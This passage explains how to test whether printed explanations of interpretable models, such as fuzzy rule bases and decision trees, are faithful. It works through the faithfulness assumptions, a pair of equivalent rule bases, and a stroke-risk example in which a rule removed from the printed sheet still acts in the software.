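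People can also predict a model well without knowing its rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 23 participants predicted at least 80% of an AI's decisions after seeing entirely correct explanations. Only 12 could state the AI's rule, while nine stated a wrong one and two reported no pattern.

### What the tests assume

Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind researchers' tests of faithfulness:

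- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
- **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

They present these as what the field already relies on, and leave open whether they are true. Rule-based models provide counterexamples to all three.

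Tests that remove the "most important" inputs and check that the output changes rely on the linearity assumption. This assumption fails whenever a rule joins two conditions with AND, because each condition's effect then depends on the other.

An explanation method can be faithful even if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs, which the prediction assumption rules out. The seven-line stroke list gives the same risk to a 60-year-old and a 61-year-old with none of the listed conditions, but the abductive explanation grows from four parts to six because the list's logic changes abruptly between those ages.

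The model assumption implies that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's, which is the reason for measuring fidelity. It also implies that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions. This second implication is a problem for rule bases A and B. They predict the same change in blood pressure at every dose, so a method that explained them differently would count as unfaithful.

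### Two rule bases under the same tests

In rule base A, the consequents are y = x for a low dose and y = x − 15 for a high dose. In rule base B, both are y = −0.5x. Here are the test results for a dose of 4 mg:

| Test | Rule base A | Rule base B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | −2 | −2 |
| Output after raising the dose to 5 mg | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Weights of the "low" and "high" rules | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
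| What each rule adds to the output | 2.4 and −4.4 | −1.2 and −0.8 |
| Output without the "high" rule | 4 | −2 |

If the model assumption were true, A and B would have the same reasoning process, so a method that printed different rules for them would be unfaithful. But exact printouts of A and B have to differ, because the programs store different numbers and calculate different intermediate results.

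We can resolve this by specifying whether an explanation describes a program's behaviour or its calculation. "Pressure falls by half a unit per milligram" completely describes the behaviour of both programs, while "IF dose is low THEN y = x" describes a calculation that only program A performs. A's printed rules therefore correctly describe its stored parameters, but they are not the only correct description of its behaviour. A pharmacologist who concluded from them that the drug raises blood pressure would be wrong about the behaviour, even though the printout contains no error.

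Changing the dose cannot distinguish the two programs, but removing a rule can. This matters to anyone editing the model. Deleting the "high" rule from B changes nothing, whereas deleting it from A produces a model in which the drug raises blood pressure at every dose above zero.

Decision trees have the same ambiguity. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) describe a model that predicts 1 only if two conditions both hold. One tree tests the first condition and then the second, and another reverses the order. The trees always agree on complete records, but a standard measure of importance gives whichever condition the tree tests last twice the importance of the other. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, the researchers found an average of 12,785 nearly optimal small trees, which represented only 2,135 different functions.

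One method converts each decision tree into a short logical formula that is the same for every tree with the same predictions. The formula leaves out the arbitrary order in which a tree checks its conditions, but that order can matter when data are missing. If two equivalent trees check the same two conditions in opposite orders, and a record lacks the first condition but the second is false, the tree that starts with the first gets stuck. The tree that starts with the second correctly predicts 0, as does the formula. The formula is therefore faithful to both trees on complete records, but it does not describe how the first tree handles incomplete ones. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) shows that the conversion can take exponentially long for some trees, and can give a wrong verdict on whether two trees are equivalent if certain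 constraints do not hold.

A model's predictions can determine its internal weights if little else in the model can vary. The rules in Seror's lottery model have no adjustable numbers. If two rules always recommended the same choice, the data could determine only their combined weight. Seror proves that the data determine every rule's weight when the rules disagree in enough different ways. The proof needs 12 groups of similar lottery pairs with enough disagreement, and 41 of the 50 groups had it. Requiring constant consequents similarly removed the ambiguity in the drug example. Both results hold only within the chosen design, so they cannot rule out a different kind of model with the same predictions.

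### Causal and semantic faithfulness

A rule can describe the right calculation in the wrong words. The August 2026 paper *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* separates these two issues. Its language model passes information through named concepts such as "sports", and the score of each possible next word is

score = Σ φ_c + ρ,

where φ_c is the contribution of concept c. The residual ρ is the part that no concept accounts for.

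Causal faithfulness means that the named variable affects the output as the explanation implies. Semantic faithfulness means that the variable's description is accurate and that the explanation specifies how much of the output it covers. The paper's example is a variable called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Changing this variable may have the predicted effect even though its name omits the gender information.

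The paper lists five conditions, which translate into questions about a fuzzy rule:

| Kind of faithfulness | Condition | Question about a fuzzy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Nativeness | Does the software calculate this rule's firing strength and use it in the output? |
| Causal | Agreement | Does the rule predict how the output responds to a change, within a stated tolerance? |
| Causal | Validity | Did training prepare the model for such changes? |
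| Semantic | Interpretation | Does "high" in the model cover the values that a reader would call high? |
| Semantic | Coverage | How much of the output comes from the printed rules, and does the printout report the rest? |

An exact printout of an ordinary ANFIS meets the first condition by design, but "mean radius is LOW" in HyperANFIS does not, because the software never checks separately whether mean radius is low. Answering the question about the word "high" requires evidence about readers as well as the model, and the cointension test covers only part of that question.

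Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that for models people can read directly, researchers could measure predictive performance instead of fidelity, because there is no black box to compare an explanation with. This is reasonable if the printed model is identical to the software. But developers round numbers, merge fuzzy sets and leave out conditions when they print a neuro-fuzzy model, so researchers still need to compare the printed model with the software.

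### The tests in order on one small model

Suppose a hospital trains a neuro-fuzzy model to predict stroke risk and gets three rules:

- Rule 1: IF age is old AND pressure is high THEN risk = 20%.
- Rule 2: IF age is young THEN risk = 4%.
- Rule 3: IF a clerk opened the file on a Monday THEN risk = 30%.

"Old" rises in a straight line from 0 at age 40 to 1 at age 80, and "young" is 1 minus "old". "High" is a bell curve centred at 160. A cardiologist approves rules 1 and 2 and crosses out rule 3. The developer then removes rule 3 from the printed sheet but not from the software.

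We first recalculate an output from the sheet. A 70-year-old with a pressure of 160 is old to degree 0.75, young to degree 0.25 and has high pressure to degree 1. The two printed rules therefore give 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 4 = 16%. The software also gives 16% if a clerk opened the file on a Tuesday, but it gives 23% if the clerk opened it on a Monday. On Mondays, the rule missing from the sheet fires at 1, which brings the total firing strength to 2 and the output to (15 + 1 + 30) / 2 = 23%. The approved rules supply only 8 of those 23 percentage points, so if the sheet had included its coverage, it would have shown a residual of 15.

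With rule 3 back on the sheet, we change the inputs:

| File opened on | Pressure 160 | Pressure 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 23.0% | 23.0% |
| Tuesday | 16.0% | 15.9% |

The weekday changes the risk by about seven percentage points. The pressure makes almost no difference because training has stretched the width of the "high" set to 200, so a pressure of 120 is still "high" to degree 0.98.

The shares do not show this. If patients like this one arrive evenly across the five weekdays, the average shares are 67.5% for rule 1, 22.5% for rule 2 and 10% for rule 3, so the rule with the ineffective condition looks the most important.

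Deleting a whole rule doesn't show whether it describes the computation. Deleting rule 1 lowers the Tuesday prediction from 16% to 4%, which shows only that the rule matters. Deleting rule 3 lowers the Monday prediction by 7 percentage points, although the rule had contributed 15, because its weight shifts to the other rules. Deleting a single condition is more informative. Without "pressure is high" in rule 1, the prediction changes by less than 0.3 percentage points for any pressure between 90 and 200.

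Finally, we give nurses the three rules in words and ask what the model predicts for a 70-year-old with a pressure of 120 and a Tuesday file. A nurse would probably reason that 120 is not high, so only rule 2 applies, and answer 4%, but the software gives 15.9%. A nurse who also had the membership functions and a calculator would get the right answer, so the formula behind rule 1 is causally faithful. The sentence the cardiologist approved is not semantically faithful, because its "high" includes normal blood pressure.

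Rule 1 as worded therefore fails the tests, while the Monday rule passes. Replacing rule 1 with "IF age is old THEN risk = 20%" would make the sheet more accurate, though the cardiologist might well find the new rule less convincing.
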